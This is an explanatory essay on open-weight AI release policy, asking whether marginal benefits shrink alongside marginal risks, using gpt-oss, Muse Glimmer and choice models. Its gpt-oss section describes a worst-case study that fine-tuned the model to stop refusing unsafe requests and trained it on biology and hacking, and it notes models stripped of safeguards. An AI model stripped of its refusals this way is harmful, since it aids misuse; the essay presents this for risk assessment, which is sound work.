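# Whether the marginal benefits of open release shrink as open models improve

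## Open weights, the open frontier and what "marginal" means

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, also called parameters, are the billions or trillions of numbers that a model acquires in training, and they determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Well-known open-weight models include Meta's Llama and the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi series from Chinese companies. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only through a website or a programming interface (API).

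Whether developers should publish model weights has been a policy question since at least 2023, when a US presidential order asked the Commerce Department for a report on the subject. Developers often argue that a release adds little risk because the new model is no more capable than models anyone can already download. The same reasoning seems to imply that the release adds little benefit. Judging either claim requires knowing what a release changes and what to compare it with.

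Publishing a model's weights lets people run it on their own or rented machines, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential records to the developer. People can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach it a language its makers neglected, at far less than the cost of training a model from scratch. Researchers can study the model's internals and keep a fixed copy so that others can repeat their experiments. Repeating experiments is hard with closed models because their developers regularly retire them.

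In return, the developer gives up the ability to see what people do with the model or to take it back. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that wrote the report, pointed out in 2024 that users can keep sharing copies after a website removes the original, and that the French company Mistral AI had released one model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Users can also fine-tune a model to remove the refusals its developer trained into it. Users of closed models find prompts that get round the refusals too, but the developer can at least cut off their accounts.

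A model with open weights may not be open source, because its developer can withhold the training data or the code and attach conditions. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, published the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November 2026. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence permits use, modification and redistribution, but a company that sells the model as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement.

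The open frontier is the highest capability available in any open-weight model at a given date. The closed frontier is the highest capability available in any model, including those that people can reach only through a developer's service, so it is never below the open frontier. The open baseline is the set of open-weight models already available when someone judges a new release.

### Marginal risk and marginal benefit

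The usual way of judging a release comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond the risk from closed models or older technologies such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, credits the idea to a slightly earlier policy brief by some of Kapoor and Bommasani's group.

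The definition was a response to a gap in the research. A study might show that an open model gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens without testing whether a web search would give the same information. The paper laid out six steps for a fuller analysis. An analyst identifies the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources, then describes how much of that harm already happens and what defences exist. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that open models make things worse. The last two steps are to assess how easily society could strengthen its defences and to state the assumptions behind the analysis. The paper applied these steps to seven studies, on subjects from bioweapons to voice-cloning scams. Stanford CRFM's project page, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), reports that six of the seven were incomplete, and adds that an incomplete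 analysis is not necessarily flawed.

The paper applies no such procedure to benefits. It discusses five, including innovation, scientific research and lower market concentration, and derives them from how open models differ from closed ones. It does not address what one more open model adds when there are already many.

The NTIA's report defines marginal risks and benefits as those that openly available weights add to what closed models or other technologies already bring. Many of the organisations that sent the agency comments had asked only for an analysis of marginal *risk*. The software company Databricks went further and wrote that the benefits of open models "substantially outweigh the marginal risks", which unevenly compares total benefits with only the added risks. Much of the dispute over open release comes down to whether people make this comparison.

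Both quantities have a simple form. Let O be the open baseline and m the new model. Let H(O) be the harm to expect in a world where the models in O are open, and B(O) the benefit to expect in that world. Then:

marginal risk of m = H(O with m) − H(O)

marginal benefit of m = B(O with m) − B(O)

Both lines use the same baseline, the world without the release. Either quantity can be negative. For example, a model that helps defenders more than attackers has a negative marginal risk. Harm here also includes accidents, which the 2024 paper left out because it covered only deliberate misuse.

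### Three baselines

People who agree on these formulas still talk past one another, because they subtract different worlds.

One baseline is a world without the AI model, where people have books and web search. Comparing a release with this baseline shows whether AI matters for the task at all. A second is a world where the model exists only as a closed service, and comparing against it shows what openness adds. The third is the open baseline, which includes everything people can already download, and comparing against it shows what this particular release adds.

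The definition in Kapoor and colleagues' paper includes comparisons with web search and closed models. The NTIA's one-sentence definition does too, but the agency then set conditions that also cover open models. To count as marginal, a risk or benefit must go beyond what closed models, other technologies and already-released open models each bring. The agency included the last condition because nobody can recall released weights, so a restriction will work best on models that are not yet out.

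The marginal benefit of an open release depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a hospital clerk needs 40 minutes to write a discharge letter with the patient's records and a search engine. With a closed service the job takes 25 minutes, because the clerk must first remove everything that identifies the patient. A new open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers cuts this to 10 minutes, because the records stay in the building and the clerk can skip that step. The new model saves 30 minutes a letter compared with web search and 15 compared with the closed service, but it saves nothing if the hospital already runs an older open model that also takes 10 minutes.

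Marginal harm also depends on what a release is compared with. A new open model is much more useful to a scammer who wants to write thousands of fraudulent letters than a closed service that may notice and close his account. But it doesn't help him at all if he already has an open model that writes such letters equally well and whose refusals have been removed.

In both cases, the zero depends on the older open model being comparable, meaning that it would serve this particular user about as well as the new one. Equal test scores do not guarantee that. Under the NTIA's conditions, the hospital's gain would not count as marginal because it fails the comparison with models that are already open, even if it meets the other two conditions.

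To tell whether the benefits of open release shrink as open models improve, we have to compare new models with the open baseline. Comparisons with search engines or closed services cannot answer the question, because neither changes when someone publishes another open model. One drawback of the open baseline is that it rises with every release, and critics fear that many small steps add up to a large one. The NTIA warned that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to distribute another. It also noted that most research examines models that are already out, so the research describes the baseline well but is much less informative about what the next release will do.

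### Where the open baseline stands

Most estimates of how far the open frontier trails the closed one are given in months. The usual method takes an open model's score on its release date and finds when a closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, keeps a running list called *Open-weight models*, which puts the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May lag corresponded to 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a difference it compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

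A more recent count comes from Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models. He compares models from different years on a fixed scale, the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026) summarises his results. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out, the model matched Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Most other leading open models had been two to six months behind at release, with DeepSeek-R1 at 130 days and Kimi K3 at 95. On 3 December 2026 K3.1 Pro was still the best open model, at 337 points against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Its lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

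Measuring the lag in months can make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it feels. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates this with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June, the model scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's other measure, the Intelligence Index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already scored 60.

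The choice of test matters even more. In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt the Intelligence Index so that 60% of it rests on private test sets or hidden answers, which developers cannot train on. The change widened the gap between the top closed model and the top open one from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to protect their questions, and a host that serves a degraded copy would make open models look worse than they are.

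The lag also differs by subject. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in mid-2026 that the strongest open model on its hacking tests trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for earlier open models. Epoch's cyber index put the lag at six to seven months in October, but the tests differ, so the later figure does not show that the gap has widened again. Open models seem to be further behind in hacking than in general ability, and describing a single "open frontier" hides this difference.

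The value of one more open release depends as much on how close the open models are to one another as on how far they are from the closed ones. If several open models score about the same, a new one at that level is likely to have a near equal. In 2026 the spacing changed every few months. At the end of April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) had two open models tied at 54 and another at 52. By mid-June GLM-5.2 had a clear lead. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gives it 51 and the next three models 44, 44 and 43. The company had revised its index in between, and Kimi K2.6 fell from 54 to 43 without changing, so only scores from the same version are comparable. In September the leaders were close again, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 within three points of one another.

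That bunching did not last either. When the rebuilt index appeared in late October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, but Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best score among downloadable models was 32, shared by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026). About a week later Moonshot released the weights, which raised the top open score by 14 points. The top closed score rose to 65 in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, leaving the best open model 19 points behind.

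On other measures, how far K3.1 Pro stands out from other open models depends on the task. Arena, a website where people choose blind between two models' answers, had Kimi K3 at 1488 points at the end of November, Qwen 3.8 Max at 1484 and K3.1 Pro at 1483. The margins of error are four to eight points, so this is a tie, and IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) treats it as one. Yet K3.1 Pro led all open models on the same site's ranking for agents, which work through long tasks with tools. In the comparison table in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, K3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 score 80.6, 80.0 and 79.6 on one biology test, but 38.1, 15.7 and 8.1 on a set of scientific research tasks.

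The open baseline also depends on the user's hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 1.4 terabytes even after heavy compression, far more than a home computer can run. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an overview by the software analyst firm RedMonk, notes that the large open models of 2026 are mostly Chinese, while American ones tend to be smaller and easier to run locally. For someone with a single graphics card, the baseline consists of those smaller models. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models of that size match the closed frontier within a year, so the best open model a clinic can run on one workstation may be several months behind the best one a company can run in its own data centre.

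## The argument that risk and benefit shrink together

The symmetry argument applies the developers' claim about small added risks to benefits as well. It has four steps:

1. For each person who would use the new model, the open baseline already contains a comparable one.
2. People who want to do harm can therefore already do it with the older model, so the release gives them no new option.
3. People who want to do something useful can already do that with the older model too, so the release gives them no new option either.
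4. The marginal risk and the marginal benefit are therefore both close to zero.

In the notation used earlier, premise 2 amounts to H(O with m) ≈ H(O), and premise 3 to B(O with m) ≈ B(O). The net effect of the release is its marginal benefit minus its marginal risk:

net effect = [B(O with m) − B(O)] − [H(O with m) − H(O)]

If both premises hold, each bracket is close to zero and so is the whole.

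Premises 2 and 3 rest on the same inference, from "has a comparable model" to "gains nothing". A developer who accepts it for fraudsters but rejects it for hospitals has to explain how the two differ. One possible answer is that ordinary users need a wider range of things than misusers do, so premise 1 holds for the fraudster but fails for a clinic that works in Swahili. A release can also help people who never download the model and gain no new option, for instance by forcing other companies to cut their prices. But some differences favour the misuser, since a new model that matches an old one on every test may still be cheaper to run or have refusals that are easier to remove.

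The two halves of the argument usually appear separately. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and the GLM developer Z.ai, makes the half about risk. It says that a model that merely replicates capabilities already cheap and accessible elsewhere adds minimal risk. It also describes benefits such as independent scrutiny, research, offline use and competition, but these are benefits of openness in general. It tells developers to weigh the added risk against the added benefit without explaining how to work out what a replica adds.

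The claim about benefit tends to come from disappointed users. *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes one who came close to making both claims. He wrote that the model's tendency to invent facts killed "what little use it might have" and that it posed "next to zero risk because it just isn't very capable". But he was describing a weak model, which adds little harm or good even if nobody has released another. The symmetry argument also applies to a very strong model, as long as an equally strong one is already out.

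### Mixed baselines

Comparing total benefits with marginal risks, as Databricks did, can hide the way marginal risks and benefits shrink together. It measures benefits against a world with no open models, but risks against a world that already has them. What older models already make possible therefore counts toward the benefits but not the risks, which makes the benefits look large and the risks small.

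Suppose ten comparable models come out one after another. The first brings 100 units of benefit and 20 of harm, and each of the other nine adds 2 units of benefit and 1 of harm. Together the nine add 18 units of benefit and 9 of harm, a net gain of 9. A developer who counts the first model's benefit again with each later release will set 100 units of benefit against 1 of added harm and claim a net gain of 99 every time, or 891 for all nine. An opponent who recounts the first model's harm instead will set 20 units of harm against 2 of added benefit and claim a net loss of 18 every time, or 162 in all.

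If people measure each release against everything that came before it, the marginal benefits add up to the total benefit, here 118. Mixed figures add up to far more, which shows the error.

An analyst may also choose another baseline, such as a closed service, as long as it is the same for harm and for benefit.

Even careful documents can invite the mistake of comparing the total benefits of openness with the marginal risks of a release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that without open weights, communities in poorer regions risk exclusion from AI's benefits. It adds that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh "the additional risk of releasing weights openly". This is sound as a comparison between a world with open weights and one without them, but it doesn't follow that a community with several good models to download would face exclusion if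 one developer withheld another model. Tse and colleagues describe their method as weighing "openness against its marginal risks", which also compares a total with a margin, though they add that the general benefits cannot settle whether a developer should release a particular model.

### What OpenAI measured before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Both are text-only, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The larger fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics card, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

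OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions the company asked before releasing gpt-oss-120b. The first, about the absolute level of danger, was whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking. The second, about marginal risk, was whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. High is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

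To answer them, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, simulated a group of attackers with machine-learning expertise, access to specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist material, including lab protocols into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. They trained another on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which players break into a system to find a hidden string.

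For biology, they compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High.

| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (unwritten know-how, multiple choice) | Level with Kimi K2 | One point higher |
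| ProtocolQA (finding errors in lab protocols) | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 | Lower |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on making a biological threat) | Within the noise of all three | Lower |
| TroubleshootingBench (faults in unpublished protocols) | Higher than all three, by a statistically significant margin | Lower |

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished, so they are missing from that comparison.

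Fine-tuning barely improved the model's hacking. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error, and the model stayed below o3 on every test. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve three-quarters of them. The paper compares the model's hacking ability only with o3's. This helps readers judge how far gpt-oss was from High, but not what the release added to the open baseline, because o3 was never open.

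OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release "may contribute a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier.

The evidence for that conclusion is good but uneven. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so the tests understate what an attacker could get out of them and overstate gpt-oss's lead. Most of the table therefore supports the conclusion more strongly than it seems to. The TroubleshootingBench results are harder to reconcile with it. The questions come from protocols that scientists had used in their own labs and that nobody had put online, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and even the version of gpt-oss without extra training beat the other open models. Wallace and colleagues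 also judge added risk only by test scores, though they concede in their limitations section that a model could add risk by being easier to run or to fine-tune. thezvi pointed out that gpt-oss is much faster and cheaper to run than Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, though he was unsure whether this mattered to attackers.

METR (2025), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI told METR that it had internal thresholds for High capability in biology and chemistry but did not share them. Outsiders can therefore check the claim that gpt-oss was close to other open models more easily than the claim that it was safely below High. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

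One weakness of the comparison with other open models is that it depends on the date. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call it a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, noting that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Even before the release, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking had made gpt-oss look less exceptional than it had when SecureBio tested it. It is also unclear whose models belong in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies count the models their competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

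### What people thought gpt-oss was worth

Nobody tested the benefits of gpt-oss with the same care. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that "far more good than bad will come from it". In the announcement that thezvi reproduces, he listed as benefits privacy, people's ability to control and modify their own AI, new kinds of research and products, and an open set of AI tools built in the United States. He also compared the larger model's performance with that of OpenAI's closed models o4-mini and o3.

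Most of these are benefits over closed models. People who wanted a private model they could modify already had DeepSeek R1 and the Qwen models. The claimed benefits over existing open models were that gpt-oss was American and that it was "the best and most usable open model in the world", which many people disputed. OpenAI's public case therefore measured risks largely against open models but described benefits largely against closed ones. This is a milder version of the mixed-baseline error, since OpenAI did at least compare the benefits of gpt-oss with those of other models.

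Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, came closer to describing a marginal benefit in *gpt-oss*, a post on his blog, Interconnects. He called the release "a phenomenal step for the open ecosystem, especially for the West and its allies". American open models had been falling further behind Chinese ones, and businesses trusted OpenAI's name. Researchers could read the raw reasoning of an OpenAI model for the first time and study in its weights how it ranks conflicting instructions. An equally capable Chinese model would not have offered any of this. Lambert also expected that serving the larger model would cost at most a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o4-mini, but this again compares it with a closed model. He was less enthusiastic about the release's value to academics, because OpenAI had not published the base models (the versions before they learn to follow instructions)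 and he expected researchers to keep using small Qwen models.

Lambert wrote that Meta and Chinese developers had shown OpenAI "that there was no risk here". That claim goes further than OpenAI's paper, which found a small added risk in biology and warned that the measurements were noisy.

Other people saw no benefit either. In reactions VentureBeat collected the day after the release, Teknium, a co-founder of the open-model company Nous Research, called it "a legitimate nothing burger". Another commentator predicted that nobody would train good new models from it and that it would create no new uses. Artificial Analysis ranked the larger model first among American open models but behind DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 235B. On the Aider Polyglot test, it scored 41.8%, against 59.1% for Kimi K2 and 56.9% for DeepSeek R1.

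These scores don't account for model size, so they don't show that the marginal benefit was nil. DeepSeek R1 has 671 billion parameters. Someone with a single 80-gigabyte card can't easily run it, so its better score doesn't make gpt-oss redundant for them. The relevant comparison is with open models of similar size, and users disagreed about it. One user quoted by thezvi said that gpt-oss often did worse than Qwen models a quarter of its size. Another preferred it to Kimi K2, R1 and Qwen 3 after testing them all. Some of the disagreement came from faulty set-ups. One tester's score for the larger gpt-oss model rose from 35.5% to 40.2% when he switched hosting companies, a difference about as large as SecureBio's estimate of the model's lead over DeepSeek in biology.

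### When both terms are small

If the symmetry argument is right about a release like this one, the release adds little harm and little benefit. Its net effect is the small benefit minus the small harm, which may be positive or negative, so it doesn't follow that the release is harmless or pointless.

If a release raises the yearly chance of a disaster killing a million people by 1 in 100,000, it causes an expected 10 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, a value governments commonly assume for this kind of calculation, the harm is $100 million a year. If a million people each get $100 a year of extra value from the model, the benefit is also $100 million, and the two cancel out. The release is a bad idea if the true added risk is 2 in 100,000, and a good one if users gain $200 each instead. No test of biology knowledge can distinguish a risk of 1 in 100,000 from one of 2 in 100,000. Wallace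 and colleagues report margins of error of several percentage points on the test scores alone, and converting a score into a probability of disaster adds more uncertainty.

"Small" can also mean small compared with the total, which tells us little about the size of the harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. A release that adds 1% to an existing risk of pandemics may matter more than one that adds 50% to the volume of spam.

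People who thought the misuse risk of gpt-oss was low still disagreed about whether its release was good overall. thezvi thought the release was a huge mistake even ignoring misuse, because rival companies, especially in China, could train their own models on its outputs and catch up faster. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, saw real risks and a roughly 25% chance that OpenAI's policy would in hindsight have classed the model as High, but still thought the release made the world safer on balance. Their disagreement was about effects that the biology tests don't measure.

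If the marginal risk and benefit nearly cancel out, withholding the model also does little harm. Since nobody can recall released weights, that is a reason to wait when in doubt, though a weak one if someone else is about to release a similar model.

### What it would mean for benefits to compound

A common reply to the symmetry argument is that the benefits of open models compound while their risks saturate. Risks saturate when misusers already have a model good enough for their purposes, so further models of the same capability add almost nothing to the total harm. "Compound" is vaguer. Tse and colleagues use it to warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up to a large one. Benefits can add up in the same way while each release contributes less than the one before, so a growing total doesn't show that marginal benefits are holding steady.

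To separate the possible meanings of "shrink together," let b be the marginal benefit of a release and h its marginal harm, both tracked across a series of comparable releases.

**Benefits (b) shrink with each release but stay above zero.** If this is right, premise 3 is false when read strictly, and no further open model is useless. But a positive b justifies a release only if h is smaller. Someone who holds this view and also believes that risks have completely saturated can conclude that every further release does some good, but that conclusion depends mostly on the belief about risk.

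**Benefits shrink more slowly than risks.** In this case b and h both fall, and the ratio of b to h rises. Suppose the first release brings 10 units of benefit and 40 of harm, and with each later release the benefit falls by a tenth and the harm by half. The second release brings 9 units of benefit and 20 of harm, the third 8.1 and 10, and the fourth about 7.3 and 5. From the fourth release on, each new model does more good than harm. The net gain peaks at the seventh release and then shrinks, and by the ten thousandth it is still positive but too small to notice.

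This is enough to justify releasing one more model late in the series, but not the whole series, since total benefits overtake total harms only at the sixteenth release. Whether companies should start publishing weights might therefore have a different answer from whether they should continue. The ratio of b to h can also rise without b ever exceeding h. If b starts at a tenth of h and climbs towards a half, every release does more harm than good.

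**Benefits grow with each release.** This is the literal meaning of "compound", as with interest on savings, and the only reading on which the marginal benefits of open release do not shrink. On this reading, the case for publishing another model would also improve as more become available, provided that harms don't grow just as fast. For b to rise, existing models have to make new ones more valuable, for instance because people have already built software that works with all of them.

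Lambert makes an argument of this kind in a post on Interconnects. He wrote that there is "a strength in numbers" among Chinese companies, whose many open releases reinforce one another and have made publishing strong models standard practice. But he also observed that people had built their workflows and expertise on Qwen because its releases were frequent and easy to use, and that they would not all switch to OpenAI's model at once. If people's tools and habits favour one family of models, the next Qwen model may be worth more than an equally good model from a newcomer because of the earlier Qwen releases.

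Misusers can also build on one another's work. Özcan and colleagues count thousands of open models on the sharing site Hugging Face from which users have deliberately removed every safeguard, including hundreds of versions of gpt-oss. Once people learn to do this to one model, they can do it to the next more quickly. Anyone who argues that benefits grow because models share tools has to explain why harms would not grow for the same reason. The usual explanation is that misusers need only one good model, while everyone else benefits from having many.

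## What variety adds when open models are equally capable

The symmetry argument begins with the premise that everyone who would use a new model already has a comparable one. People usually defend that premise with benchmark scores, but a score is an average over many questions, and two models can reach the same average by getting different questions right.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If they fail on the same 20, a user gains nothing from having both. If their failures are unrelated, both models fail on only about 4 questions, and a user who always knew which one to ask could get about 96 right. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier work on prediction systems, which found that, for many tasks, equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same person.

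### Differences that scores leave out

Two models that gave identical answers to every test question could still differ in ways that decide whether someone can use them. Size, licence and country of origin can all rule a model out. A text-only model like gpt-oss can't read a scanned form, and two models with the same English score may perform very differently in Swahili. A researcher who wants to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data needs a model whose developer has published that data.

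People can create some of these differences themselves by modifying a model they already have. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) describes researchers who trained OpenAI's GPT-2 on a large body of Spanish text and Meta's Llama 2 on Chinese instructions. An Nvidia team shrank a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model to 8 billion parameters. Another group combined a vision model with an open language model to make SkinGPT-4, which people can use to discuss pictures of skin diseases.

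This weakens the case for each new release, since one adaptable model can replace several specialised ones. But adapting a model takes money and skill, and it can lower quality. Researchers found that extreme compression significantly reduced Llama 3's performance. Further training also does not change who made a model, what its licence allows or whether anyone can inspect the text it was first trained on.

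### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is hard to judge by comparing it only with the most capable open models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the model has 30 billion parameters and would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta reduced this to less than 20 gigabytes, partly by storing each weight in four bits, so the model runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released three months later, has more than 90 times as many parameters.

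The best open models of August 2026 were far more capable than Muse Glimmer, but a student with one graphics card can't run them. She can run models about the same size as Muse Glimmer, such as Google's Gemma4-31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Meta reported that Muse Glimmer outperformed these models on half of about two dozen benchmarks, including tests of online research, code generation and reading scientific charts. On the other half, at least one of them was about as good or better. These are Meta's own results, and the tally counts a one-point win the same as a twenty-point win. Gemma is also American, so Muse Glimmer's American origin was not new at this size. Muse Glimmer did benefit people with small machines, but much less than it would have if Gemma and Qwen had not existed.

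### Putting a number on choice

Economists often estimate the value of variety with the logit model of choice, which splits the value of each option into two parts. One part is the same for everyone, such as a model's general capability. The other depends on the user's tasks, language and habits. If N models are equally capable, only the second part differs between them, and each user picks the model that suits them best.

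The logit model treats the personal parts as independent random draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the high side. With v as the shared value and ln as the natural logarithm, this gives:

expected value of the best of N models = v + 0.577 + ln N

The 0.577 is the average of a single draw and doesn't depend on N. The gain from having N models instead of one is therefore ln N, and the Nth model adds:

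ln N − ln(N − 1) = ln(N / (N − 1))

One unit on this scale is a little less than the standard deviation of a model's value across users. The second model adds 0.69 units, the sixth 0.18 and the twenty-first 0.05. In the logit model, the marginal benefit shrinks with each release but stays above zero. The second to fifth models bring more than half of the total gain from 21 models.

The average gain from each new model shrinks mostly because fewer people switch to it. A second model suits half of all users better than the first, and each of them gains about 1.4 units on average. A twenty-first model suits only one user in 21 better than the other twenty do, but that user still gains about one unit. A late release can therefore matter a lot to a few people with unusual needs even when its average benefit is tiny.

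A small average gain per person can still add up to a large total. If a unit is worth $20 a month and 10 million people choose among open models, the second model is worth about $139 million a month and the twenty-first about $10 million. But the twenty-first model's expected gain per person is about $1 a month, and few people would spend an afternoon testing it for that. The formula assumes that users already know which model suits them. Many of them won't find out, so late releases probably bring less than the formula predicts.

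N must count only the models that a particular user could run and would consider. If Gemma and Qwen were the student's only options, Muse Glimmer would be her third and would add 0.41 units. If she already had ten small models that suited her equally well, it would add 0.10. A company with its own data centre and twenty stronger models would gain less than 0.05 from it.

The result also depends on the long upper tail of the Gumbel distribution, so there is always some chance that a new model suits a user much better than any before it. If personal values were instead spread evenly between a floor and a ceiling, the best of N models would on average get N/(N + 1) of the way to the ceiling. The twenty-first model would then add only 1/77 as much as the second, compared with about 1/14 in the logit model. A ceiling seems realistic for chores such as summarising an email, where a good model already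 does nearly everything the user wants, but less realistic for open-ended work like programming or research.

### Models that resemble one another

The logit model also assumes that the personal parts are unrelated across models, so a user who finds one model unhelpful is no more likely to dislike the next. That is doubtful for models trained on much the same text. If one of them handles Swahili badly, the others probably do too.

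The nested logit model allows for this by grouping similar options into a nest. A number σ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly a user's personal values for those options are correlated. At 0 the values are unrelated, and at 1 the options are identical to the user. For N equally good models in one nest, the gain over having one shrinks from ln N to (1 − σ) ln N.

Lisk's *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (2026), a student paper from New York University, estimated σ at 0.78, with open models in one nest and closed models in another. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software developers reach hundreds of models through a single interface. The table applies Lisk's estimate to the earlier examples.

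| Model added | Gain if the models are unrelated | Gain if σ = 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| Sixth | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Twenty-first | 0.05 | 0.01 |

At this level of similarity, even the second model adds less than a sixth unrelated one would.

Lisk used weekly data on 53 models from August 2025 to February 2026. When the price of an open product rose by 1%, usage of another open product rose by about 0.13% on average, and usage of a closed one by less than 0.01%. Likewise, when the price of a closed product rose, usage of other closed products rose much more than usage of open ones. So people who leave one open model mostly go to another open model, as the symmetry argument implies.

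The figure of 0.78 is only a rough guide, though. Prices of individual models hardly moved, so Lisk had to combine them into 20 products, such as all of one company's flagship models. He also had to guess the size of the whole market. He assumed it was twice the usage he could see, and when he tried three times, σ came out above 1, which is impossible. OpenRouter data may also overstate how alike open models are. Its customers use models on other companies' servers, so they don't care whether a model fits on their own machine, and they give up the privacy of running it there. Those are some of the main reasons to choose one open model over another.

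### Who switches when a new model comes out

If models with similar scores were interchangeable, a new one that was slightly better or cheaper would quickly take users from its rivals. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) uses OpenRouter's daily figures for 249 models between 11 January and 11 April 2025 to look for this effect. Fradkin followed the releases of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

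Developers quickly adopted Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and usage settled within a few weeks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew its users mainly from the previous Claude, while usage of DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 didn't visibly change. Gemini 2.0 Flash soon overtook the models Fradkin compared it with, but none of those models lost users as it grew, and neither did the rivals of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fradkin took this as a sign that some releases expand the market.

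Developers also kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though Claude cost more than twice as much and, without its reasoning mode, scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have strengths that benchmarks miss, or that its brand and its fit with coding tools kept people loyal. He also found that single apps used several models. Users of the coding tools Cline and Roo Code relied most on Claude 3.7 Sonnet but also sent a good deal of work to Gemini and DeepSeek.

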